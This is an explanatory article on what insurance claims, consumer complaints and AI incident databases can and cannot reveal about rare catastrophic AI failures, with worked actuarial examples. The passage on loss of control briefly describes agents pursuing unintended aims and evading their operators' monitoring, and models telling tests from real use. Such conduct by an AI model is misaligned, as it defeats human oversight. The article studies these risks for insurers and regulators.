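# What loss and claims data can and cannot reveal about rare catastrophic AI failures

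## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Loss data are records of past harm. For artificial intelligence (AI), they include insurance claims, consumer complaints and incident logs, which are lists of harmful or nearly harmful events that a company, a regulator or the public keeps. A catastrophic AI failure is an event that AI causes or enables and whose harm, such as mass deaths or damage across a whole economy, is far larger than any on record. By definition, loss data contain no such failure. Insurers, regulators and researchers want to know whether the growing number of small harms on record carries any information about the probability of a very large one.

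In motor insurance, past losses predict future ones well. To estimate next year's claims, an insurer counts the crashes of the past few years and adjusts for changes in traffic and repair costs. The estimate is usually close because car accidents are numerous, mostly happen separately, and are similar from year to year. They have nearly all the properties that make a risk easier to insure, as listed in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). These properties are many similar and independent units at risk, accidental losses with a definite time, place, cause and amount, a calculable chance of loss, and affordable premiums.

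Independence matters most for the arithmetic. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of which AI risks insurers publicly cover or exclude, includes it among six criteria because the law of large numbers requires it. Under that law, the average of many independent outcomes settles close to its expected value. Suppose an insurer covers a million drivers, each with a 5% chance of a claim each year. It expects 50,000 claims, and if the drivers crash independently, the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is about 218 claims, less than half of one percent of the expected number. Now suppose all million cars share one component that has a 5% chance of failing each year and produces a claim from every driver when it does. The expected number of claims is still 50,000, but the standard deviation is about 218,000. On average, the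 insurer receives a million claims in one year out of twenty and none in the other nineteen.

A catastrophic AI failure could resemble the shared component, and it would also be rare, perhaps the first of its kind. Even ordinary AI losses are scarce in claims files so far, according to Allianz's *AI Risk*. AI also changes from year to year, while driving stays roughly the same. OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). AI agents, models that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision, can finish jobs that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Leading models keep their position for months at most. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra and Claude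 Fable 5.1 at the top of the research group Epoch AI's capability index, but their successors had replaced them by the time of Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). A two-year record therefore mixes the harms of several generations of systems, a form of what statisticians call non-stationarity.

### Frequency, severity and the tail

Actuaries, the statisticians of insurance, split the cost of losses into frequency (how often losses occur) and severity (how large each one is). Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from frontier AI, start from the simplest model that joins the two, the compound Poisson process:

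X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of loss events up to time t. The events arrive at random but at a steady average rate. Each Z is the size of one loss, drawn independently from the same distribution, and X(t) is the total loss up to time t. The average total is the event rate times the length of time times the average loss size.

A count of harms means little without the exposure, which is the amount of use that could have produced a harm. For cars, the usual unit of exposure is miles driven; for AI, it might be queries answered or agents running. Dividing the number of harms by the exposure gives the rate of harm. If the numbers of users and harms both double, the rate per user stays the same, and the product is as safe as before.

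The following losses are invented. An insurer covers 1,000 firms that use AI, for twenty years, so the exposure is 20,000 firm-years.

| Size of each loss | Number in 20 years | Combined cost | Share of total cost | Return period of a loss at least this large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10,000 | 1,800 | $18 million | 11% | about 4 days |
| $100,000 | 180 | $18 million | 11% | about 5 weeks |
| $1 million | 18 | $18 million | 11% | 1 year |
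| $10 million | 1 | $10 million | 6% | 10 years |
| $100 million | 1 | $100 million | 61% | 20 years |

The firms suffered 2,000 losses, a frequency of 0.1 per firm per year. The average severity was $82,000, although nine in ten losses were only $10,000 each. Multiplying frequency by severity gives $8,200, the amount the insurer has to collect from each firm each year just to pay the losses.

A single $100 million loss accounts for most of that amount. Without it, the figure is $3,200. Suppose the loss came in the twentieth year, and the insurer had charged $4,000 based on the first nineteen. The insurer would have looked comfortably profitable until then, but ended with $80 million in premiums against $164 million in losses. A record like this has thousands of small losses from which to estimate frequency, but its average cost depends mostly on the largest one or two.

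The last column of the table gives the return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. A loss with a return period of 200 years has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, or about 5% over a decade and 63% over two centuries. It could happen tomorrow, or twice in a decade. Tail risk is the probability and size of losses at the extreme upper end of the distribution, where return periods are long and there are few entries.

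The record supports some of these numbers much more firmly than others. If losses arrive independently and at a constant rate, 2,000 of them are enough to estimate the frequency to within about 4% at 95% confidence. The 20-year return period of the $100 million loss rests on a single event, which by the same standard is compatible with a true return period of anything from under 4 years to almost 800.

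### Three things to ask of the data

An insurer or regulator might want to know the rate of ordinary harms, whether that rate has changed, or the probability of an event larger than any on record. Each question requires different evidence, and it is easy to mistake a good answer to one for an answer to another.

Estimating the rate of ordinary harms requires only a count of them, a measure of exposure, and some confidence that the count is reasonably complete. The invented insurer has all three, so it can estimate how many claims of around $10,000 to expect next year.

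Detecting a change is harder, because it means comparing two counts that both fluctuate. A rise from 100 losses in one year to 110 in the next could easily be due to chance. For larger losses, the difficulty is statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference with a given amount of data. Suppose that losses of $1 million or more double in frequency, from one a year to two. Over five years, the insurer would expect ten of them instead of five. At the old rate, ten or more would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A typical run of losses would therefore begin to look suspicious only after about five years, and by then the insurer's clients would be using quite different AI. The count can also change because there are more users or because the claims form has a new question about AI.

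Estimating how often a loss larger than any on record will happen requires an assumption about how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. In the table, losses of at least $10,000, $100,000, $1 million and $10 million number 2,000, 200, 20 and 2, so losses become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in size. Continuing that pattern from the $10 million row gives a $1 billion loss a return period of 1,000 years, while continuing it from the $100 million row gives 200 years. The table is consistent with either estimate, and also with both being wrong, either because nothing these firms do could cost $1 billion or because a new use of AI last month created a way for such a loss to happen.

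Carpenter and colleagues think AI poses a further difficulty that most regulated risks do not. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, and needs to find out only how likely it is in patients who take the drug. With frontier AI, analysts cannot even list all the harms whose probabilities they would need to estimate. The paper sorts catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has thought of. Loss data cover only the observed ones. Treating these as the full range is what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing worse can happen than the worst that has already happened.

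### Which catastrophes

"Catastrophic AI failure" covers at least three kinds of event: misuse for mass harm, loss of control over AI agents, and the simultaneous failure of systems that many people depend on. Carpenter and colleagues instead divide the field by target (transport and other infrastructure, energy, biology, weapons), because each category has its own causal pathways and possibly its own distribution of losses. The same reasoning applies to the three kinds of event listed here.

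Misuse for mass harm is deliberate, and the standard example is a person using a model to make a biological or chemical weapon. Carpenter and colleagues take up Holden Karnofsky's argument that the people who know how to make such a weapon have so far been almost entirely different from the people who would want to use one, and that a sufficiently capable model could give the second group the skills of the first. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in making such weapons. The probability of an attack depends on how many people intend one, what a model can teach them, whether its safeguards hold, and how hard the materials are to get. Claims data on faulty chatbot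 advice seem unlikely to help estimate any of these factors, except perhaps the reliability of safeguards.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. The cause is the system's own behaviour, so no malicious person is needed. For instance, an agent might pursue an aim its operators did not intend and evade their monitoring. In a report using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as autonomous operation. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Newer models have since overtaken the ones they assessed, so their judgement is a poor guide to current systems.

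Simultaneous failure can happen with neither a villain nor a wayward agent. Many firms build their products on the same few models, and a fault in one of those models can reach all of them together. Leung and colleagues regard this concentration as the one truly new problem that AI poses for insurance. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who argues that insurers could absorb a very large loss at a single client but cannot readily price a mistake by an AI provider that hits many clients at once. Something on this scale has happened with shared technology more broadly: industry assessments put the losses from a November 2025 outage at one major technology provider at between $5 billion and $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. (Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for something else, chiefly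 effects on jobs and on human autonomy.)

One route can also lead to another. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), a paper on pricing the risks of AI software subscriptions, describes an attack that spreads from one connected tool to the next, so that a single act of misuse causes a joint failure. But evidence about one route does not necessarily apply to another, and an overall "probability of AI catastrophe" adds together quantities that may have little in common.

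### From a harm to an estimate

Estimating catastrophic risk from loss data requires recording harms, using those records to estimate how often harms occur, extending that estimate to rare, extreme losses, and moving from single failures to failures that happen together. A hypothetical example of a harm is a company's AI agent deleting a customer's files.

The deletion enters a record only if someone notices it, connects it to the agent and reports it. Allianz says there are many incidents in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it. Omissions here affect every later estimate. If one in ten harms of every size is recorded, the estimated frequency is ten times too low at each size. If large harms are more likely to be recorded than small ones, the record also overstates the proportion of large harms.

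Calculating a failure rate from the record requires knowing the exposure, such as the number of agents in use. Ten deletions would be alarming among a thousand agents, but among ten million they might be a better rate than human clerks manage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the missing data on frequency and severity as the first gap to fill, since all pricing depends on them.

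Estimating the risk of rare, large losses from the rate of small ones means reasoning from, say, deleted files to a hospital network that loses its patient records and cannot treat people. This assumes that large losses continue the pattern of small ones, which is plausible if both have the same causes and doubtful otherwise.

Suppose 50,000 companies run the same agent, and a faulty update makes every copy delete files on the same night. A perfect record of losses at single companies would show the cost of each deletion, but not the chance of them all happening at once. In a report covered by Asia Insurance Review, the reinsurance broker Lockton Re and the AI insurer Armilla conclude that analysis of past losses becomes unreliable for this sort of risk. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* similarly argues that actuaries have mature tools for modelling losses that occur together, but that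 too few AI catastrophes have happened for anyone to fit those tools to them. Modellers therefore have to use analogues such as cloud outages and faulty software updates.

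## What insurance claims and complaints record about AI harm

Suppose an accountancy firm uses an AI agent to prepare tax returns, and the agent applies the wrong rule to some of them, so the clients owe penalties. A penalty appears in an insurer's records as an AI loss only if the client notices it and blames the firm, the firm has a policy that covers it, somebody makes a claim, and the insurer records that AI was involved.

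Many harms never become claims or complaints because nobody notices them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a plan for building an AI insurance market, points out that agents often fail silently, which means they keep running and produce answers that look right. A client who overpays a little tax as a result may never find out.

Other losses are missing from claims data because no policy covers them. Cyber insurance gives an idea of how many. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that it covers between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses. Even when a business is insured, its policy covers only 28% of the losses from an average breach.

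In the tax example, the harm also falls on a third party, meaning someone other than the policyholder. The firm's liability policy pays third parties only if they seek compensation. A job applicant whom a screening model wrongly rejects probably has no insurance against that and may not know that a model was involved. Contracts can also block a claim. According to CSIS, OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid it over the previous twelve months. The rest of the loss stays with the customer or passes to the customer's clients.

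Some disputes end in a private settlement, which may leave the cause undecided and the amount secret. A firm may also refund a client without telling its insurer, especially if the sum is below the deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays. Firms can also pay very large settlements without using insurance. CSIS reports that the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

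Each of these omissions removes more harms from the record. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes 1,000 harms. People notice 600 of them, a policy covers 200 of those, 100 lead to a claim, and the insurer marks 20 of the claims as involving AI. The record contains 2% of the harms. If the insurer trains its staff to recognise AI and they mark 60 claims the next year, recorded AI losses triple even though AI has become no more dangerous.

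### Losses cut off at the policy limit

Claims files also understate the largest losses, because an insurer pays no more than the policy limit. Statisticians call this censoring. When a payment reaches the limit, the file shows only that the loss was at least that large.

The invented insurer in the previous section had 2,000 losses totalling $164 million, including one of $100 million. If every policy had a limit of $10 million, that loss would appear as $10 million. The total would fall to $74 million and the average loss from $82,000 to $37,000. The file would contain two $10 million payments, one for a $10 million loss and the other for the $100 million loss.

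An actuary can partly correct for policy limits if the claims file shows which payments reached them. Methods for censored data treat a payment at a $10 million limit as a loss of at least $10 million, not exactly $10 million. But the actuary still cannot distinguish an $11 million loss from an $11 billion one without assuming a shape for the tail of the loss distribution, which is what the actuary is trying to estimate.

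Payout limits on AI insurance are low compared with known losses. CSIS lists cases in which AI produced false content or otherwise led to liability, with amounts ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for an airline chatbot's invented refund policy, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. If a policy as large as OpenAI's had applied to Anthropic's settlement, the claims file would have recorded only a fifth of it.

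### What insurers know so far

In July 2026 Allianz, one of the world's largest insurers, reported few confirmed AI losses and many unproven ones. It added that AI often makes a loss worse without directly causing it. Even with few confirmed losses, businesses are worried about AI, which rose from tenth place to second in a year in Allianz's annual survey of business risks.

In November, Allianz Commercial, the group's business insurer, published a longer report. It ranked AI outside the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), a copy of the press release. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) adds that most insurers are not yet set up to track AI claims. Their clients may also lack this information, since employees use public AI tools without approval and leave no record.

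Allianz Commercial now sorts AI losses into four categories. Direct losses come from an AI system's own mistake, as in a claim that a truck's driver-assistance system missed a vehicle in its blind spot. AI-related losses come from legal or management problems around AI. AI-accelerated losses come from crimes that AI makes easier, such as deepfake fraud. AI-dependency losses occur when something other than the AI fails and reliance on AI makes the damage worse.

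This broad definition of an AI loss includes lawsuits over "AI washing", in which shareholders accuse executives of exaggerating what AI does for their company. US investors filed seven AI-related class actions in 2023, 16 in 2025 and 22 in the first eight months of 2026. The AI in an AI-washing case may have worked perfectly or barely existed. An insurer that counted these suits with its vehicle-crash claims would see AI claims rise quickly but learn very little about how often AI fails.

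Losses from dependence on AI probably matter more for catastrophic risk, but ordinary claims records would not identify them as such. Hinton describes an outage in the supply-chain platform of a large retailer that used AI for forecasting, stock and warehouse work. Staff went back to paper, picked the wrong products and fell behind. Michael Daum, who leads Allianz Commercial's AI claims centre, thinks the dependence on AI contributed more to the loss than the outage did. Most insurers would still file the claim under cyber.

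Daum calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but he is guessing at the size of the unseen losses, and his employer sells insurance against such losses.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's of London market, had no claims data to analyse, so it asked its members for their opinions. In mid-2025 it offered them 65 loss scenarios and collected 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, who decide which risks to accept and at what price. Only four scenarios received enough responses to report.

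| Scenario | Viability (out of 5) | Magnitude (out of 5) | Overall impact (out of 25) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI gives clients wrong advice or service | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 |
| AI malfunction causes system downtime | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 |
| Self-driving car error injures a passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 |
| Recall of a harmful product that AI designed or made | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 |

Viability reflects how likely the respondents thought the scenario was, magnitude how much of a typical policy the loss would use up, and overall impact is the two multiplied together. The association describes the top two scores as "moderate". (Elsewhere in the same document it gives the wrong-advice scenario 2.73 for viability and 10.37 overall.)

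Each of these scenarios drew between 6 and 19 responses. For wrong advice, 58% of respondents thought a loss might reach the full policy limit. The published percentages for that scenario are consistent with 19 respondents, so 58% would be 11 people. Even if those 19 had been a random sample, the true share among all underwriters could be from about a third to four fifths.

The survey's magnitude scale also stops at the policy limit, as do the claims data the survey was meant to replace. An underwriter who feared a loss a hundred times larger than the limit could rate it no higher than 5.

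Many respondents also found the questions about their own clients hard to answer, partly because insurers often cannot tell whether a client uses AI. Even so, 45% of responses rated clients' safeguards as adequate in most cases. Trout and colleagues contrast this with a Deloitte survey in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys used different questions, so the gap only weakly suggests that underwriters are too confident.

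### The Binance theft

Even a thorough investigation may not settle whether a loss is attributable to AI. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Two days later, the company still had not established how the breach happened, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026).

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the incident report. In June, a Binance engineer downloaded a developer tool that attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September, they approached another engineer with an invented job, held several interviews, and sent a coding test that contained malware. On October 20, they used that engineer's computer and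 one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script and began emptying the wallets.

People have since emphasised different parts of this chain. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said that AI was making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). The headline of Landymore (2026), *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to staff having AI write software from plain-language instructions. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the hijacked AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI.

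An insurer handling such a loss could reasonably record it as crime, as a cyberattack or as an AI loss. If "AI loss" means one that would not have happened without AI, the insurer needs to know whether the attackers would have found another way into the developers' systems. It cannot determine this from the incident report, which describes only what the attackers did.

At more than four times the size of Anthropic's settlement, the theft would dominate any estimate of how severe AI losses can be if it were recorded as an AI loss, but it would add nothing to that estimate if it were recorded as crime. The size of the loss is also uncertain. By November 3, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets, which would leave a loss of about $3.45 billion. Binance also promised to cover its customers' losses, and customers it repays have nothing left to claim.

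### How exclusions keep a record from forming

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry comes from older policies that never mention AI. The industry calls this silent cover. Trout and colleagues estimate that it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers record these losses under cyber, professional liability or directors' liability, often without mentioning AI. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, expects existing products to absorb a few large AI losses in this way.

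Many insurers are now preparing to stop covering AI under these policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and US state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an allegation that AI was used would be enough to exclude a claim. Insurers may not apply the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to apply its own.

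Exclusions could make recorded AI losses fall while real ones rise, because they change what policyholders and insurers have reason to report. Under silent cover, neither has much reason to mention AI. An exclusion gives policyholders a reason to leave it out, since the insurer can refuse the whole claim, and gives insurers a reason to look for it. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that insurers may struggle to enforce exclusions when AI involvement is hard to prove, for example when someone may have used it to write malware. Those losses would still be recorded, but not as AI losses. Where AI involvement is obvious, a policyholder who expects a refusal may not claim, and an insurer that refuses a claim does not need to work out how large the loss was.

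Exclusions could eventually improve the record if businesses buy the missing cover back as a separate policy, because every claim under that policy would be labelled as an AI claim. Trout and colleagues report that Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects some businesses to buy such policies. But the buyers would not be typical users of AI. If insurers cannot tell careful firms from careless ones and charge them the same, the careless ones have more reason to buy.

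### Pooling claims data

CSIS wants the US government to build an AI incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on aviation's confidential system for reporting safety problems. Trout and colleagues want insurers to share their claims as well, in a common format, and combine them with public reports and policyholders' data. Each entry would describe the system and the model behind it, the kind of harm, the estimated loss and any known cause. Disclosure would be mandatory for severe incidents.

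Trout and colleagues take one of their main precedents from anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers opened confidential claims files to the American Society of Anesthesiologists, which studied how patients were harmed and developed safer practices. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Trout and colleagues say the project is widely regarded as a major driver of the improvement, although monitoring equipment also improved greatly over the same period.

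The anaesthetists were looking for causes, which they could find in detailed files without knowing how many operations had gone well. Those files covered the outcomes they wanted to prevent. A pool of AI claims could likewise help explain wrong tax advice or deleted databases, but it would contain no catastrophes to study.

Insurers have a commercial reason to resist sharing claims data, because a company with data that its rivals lack can price risks they cannot. Trout and colleagues reply that AI data goes out of date within months, so keeping it secret brings little advantage. This is reasonable, but data that goes out of date so quickly also makes the shared pool less valuable, especially for pricing. In the United States, the law is less of an obstacle than competition, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act allows insurers to pool claims data. Cyber insurers could also pool their data, but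 major ones did not set up their own data-sharing company until 2021.

AI developers have reason to keep quiet about near misses that could hurt their reputations. Trout and colleagues doubt that any voluntary system would persuade developers to share them, and cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information, so they favour compulsory disclosure. Some of their reviewers objected that companies use AI agents in so many industries that a form detailed enough to be useful might be too much work to fill in. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which would benefit from the market the paper proposes.

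Pooling insurers' claims data cannot supply information that nobody recorded. If ten insurers each file their AI losses under cyber without noting that AI was involved, their combined files still won't show which losses involved AI. For pooling to help, the insurers would first have to agree on what to ask when a claim comes in.

### What complaints can reveal

People can complain without an insurance policy or a loss that a court would recognise, so complaints record some harms that claims miss. But most people who are harmed never complain, and complaint files rarely show how many people used the product without trouble, so they cannot give a rate of harm. They can still show that one product attracts an unusually large share of a particular kind of complaint, which may be the first sign of a new problem.

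Suppose a regulator has received 1,000 complaints about one AI assistant, and 20 of them say that it gave dangerous medical advice. Among 20,000 complaints about all other assistants, 50 say the same. The comparison is between the two shares:

(20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (50 ÷ 20,000) = 2% ÷ 0.25% = 8

The share of complaints that concern dangerous advice is eight times as large for this assistant as for the others. If the shares had been equal, the regulator would have expected two or three such complaints about this assistant instead of 20. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 4.8 to 13.4.

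Drug regulators call this the proportional reporting ratio. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tested it on British reports about 15 newly marketed drugs. A drug and a reaction counted as a signal when there were at least three reports, the ratio was at least 2, and a statistical test suggested more than chance. Of 481 signals, 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the disease being treated, and 17% needed further investigation. The method rediscovered many real side effects, but a signal was only a reason to look more closely.

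Complaints have already prompted investigations of automated systems. In February 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating about 416,000 Tesla cars after receiving 354 complaints in nine months of unexpected braking while using driver-assistance features. The agency knew of no crashes at that point. Dividing 354 by 416,000 gives the rate of complaints, but the rate of unexpected braking could be far higher.

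Reading complaints can also be informative without any calculation. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, drew on complaints from bank customers who could not get a clear answer from a chatbot or reach a person. This works only if the customer knows what went wrong. Someone who loses money to a cloned voice, for example, may report an ordinary fraud.

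Medical devices show how the design of a reporting system can hide AI problems. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined US adverse-event reporting for about 950 devices that use AI or machine learning, and concluded that the existing system was insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. Reports of single malfunctions are poorly suited to detecting a model's gradual loss of accuracy as its patient population changes.

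A product can have a high ratio without being more dangerous than others. Suppose the assistant in the example has 10 million users and the others together have 5 million. It would then have two complaints of dangerous medical advice per million users, while the others would have ten. Its ratio would still be 8, because its users complain much less about other things. The ratio can also rise without any new harm. If the company fixes a billing fault that caused 600 of its 1,000 complaints, the 20 about medical advice become 5% of the remainder, and the ratio rises to 20. News coverage can also raise the ratio by prompting people to report a particular problem.

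A product can be unsafe even when its complaint record looks ordinary. In 2007, staff at the highway safety agency proposed investigating airbags that had failed to open in Chevrolet Cobalts. A review panel declined, partly because the reports did not stand out from those for similar cars. The cause was a faulty ignition switch that could cut power to the airbags, and General Motors' compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims. Comparing similar products would be even less useful if they all ran on the same faulty AI model. Dangerous advice could rise to 2% of complaints about every assistant, and the ratio comparing each assistant with the others would still be 1.

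## What AI incident databases count, and why counts are not rates

Claims and complaints require someone who was harmed to come forward. Public incident databases draw mainly on news coverage, so they include harms that no insurer or regulator has on file. In early 2026, a blog post from one of them, the AI Incident Database, rounded up three months of incidents and called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) interprets the episode as a sign of public demand for statements about which AI harms are growing. A round-up of incidents can show that a fraud is common, but not whether it is becoming more common per person or per use.

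### How the databases are built

The four most relevant collections are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, MIT's AI Incident Tracker, and RiskNet, a dataset from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications.

| Collection | Source of reports | What counts as one incident | Who rates severity | Size in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| AI Incident Database | Contributors submit mostly news articles | An event, or sometimes a cluster of events, as editors judge | No single scale covers the whole database | 1,460 incidents |
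| OECD monitor | Software scans world news | A group of articles that software treats as one event | Software | 9,218 incidents, 5,312 hazards |
| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | The same as in that database | A language model | 1,498 incidents |
| RiskNet | Software filters news archives and existing databases | A group of articles that a model matches to one another | A language model assigns one of four risk levels | 54,386 incidents |

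The AI Incident Database accepts events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether to accept it and which incident it belongs to. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most of these people send in articles they happen to read. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that a handful of contributors had each submitted hundreds of reports, and that the most active were current or former editors. If one of them stopped submitting for a year, the number of recorded incidents could fall without any change in AI.

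The OECD monitor draws its records from news articles, without contributors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news platform processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated news. The system works in a rolling four-day window, so an article published weeks later, when somebody sues, can be counted as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three were left.

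The MIT tracker labels reports from the AI Incident Database but adds no incidents of its own. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the tracker's classifier calls a version of Anthropic's Claude twice per incident, once to summarise and classify it and once to rate its severity. MIT reports that the classifier's labels match expert consensus about as well as two experts' labels match each other. It also warns that the reports are a biased sample because reporting is voluntary.

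*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the number of incidents can depend on the rule for merging articles. The researchers began with about 680 million articles and used software to find 264,776 that describe a specific AI incident. They then used a model to identify pairs about the same event. When they merged all articles connected by a chain of matches, they got a single "incident" of more than 260,000 articles. When they required every article in a group to match every other, they got 54,386 incidents. On test data with known answers, the stricter rule produced 476 groups for 351 real incidents, so the count of 54,386 is probably too high. Two thirds of the articles come from one licensed collection of Chinese news that begins in October 2023, and a jump in incidents at that date could simply reflect the new source.

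*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists among its unanswered questions whether a fault that recurs is one incident or many, and how to count a harm spread across many users. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries for 2025 when they ran their self-harm search on the AI Incident Database. Six described individual people, and three described safety tests. A language model estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two entries about chatbots in general. Similarly, a faulty update that deleted files at 50,000 companies in one night could appear in a database as one incident.

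### Three ways for a count to double

The expected number of recorded incidents is the product of three quantities:

expected count = exposure × harm rate × probability of being reported

In the invented figures below, the exposure is a year's conversations with a chatbot.

| Year | Conversations | Harms per 100,000 | Probability of being reported | Actual harms | Recorded incidents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
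| Starting point | 20 million | 1 | 10% | 200 | 20 |
| More use | 40 million | 1 | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| More dangerous | 20 million | 2 | 10% | 400 | 40 |
| More reporting | 20 million | 1 | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| Safer, but much more use | 80 million | 0.5 | 10% | 400 | 40 |

The count doubles in each of the last four rows, although the chatbot becomes more dangerous in only one of them. Knowing the number of conversations would help, but it would not distinguish the "more dangerous" year from the "more reporting" year. Dividing the count by the number of conversations gives the harm rate multiplied by the probability that a harm is reported, which is two recorded incidents per million conversations in both years.

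The probability that a harm is reported also depends on several steps. Mengesha and colleagues list six between a harm and a database entry, much like those between a harm and an insurance claim. If half the harms that reach each step pass it, one in 64 enters the database. At 60%, about one in 21 does, so the count triples with no change in the number of harms. Sudden, dramatic harms to English speakers have the best chance of being recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English might never appear, because no single victim has the means to pursue it and no journalist hears of it.

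Mengesha and colleagues defend the use of trends, arguing that a constant bias cancels out when analysts compare years. If the press covers a tenth of harms in both years, both estimated rates are too low but their ratio is correct. The argument fails if coverage changes. Abraham and colleagues found that recorded deepfake incidents were about 88% higher for each standard deviation increase in Google searches for "deepfake", after allowing for time and the availability of deepfake software, although chance could explain the result.

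Self-driving cars are one of the few cases in which counts and exposure are both available. US regulators require companies to report certain crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues found that reports of crashes involving automated driving systems rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million. Reported crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4, even though the number of reported crashes nearly doubled. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation that depends on the share of all driverless miles driven by Waymo, the largest operator. They averaged two figures for that share, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone gives between 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, so the rate fell whichever figure is used.

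Estimates of how many chatbot conversations are about self-harm, and how many of those are harmful, both rely on indirect evidence. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and has published how often its models respond badly in difficult cases. Applying those figures to all US chatbot users gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations about self-harm rose faster, from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%.

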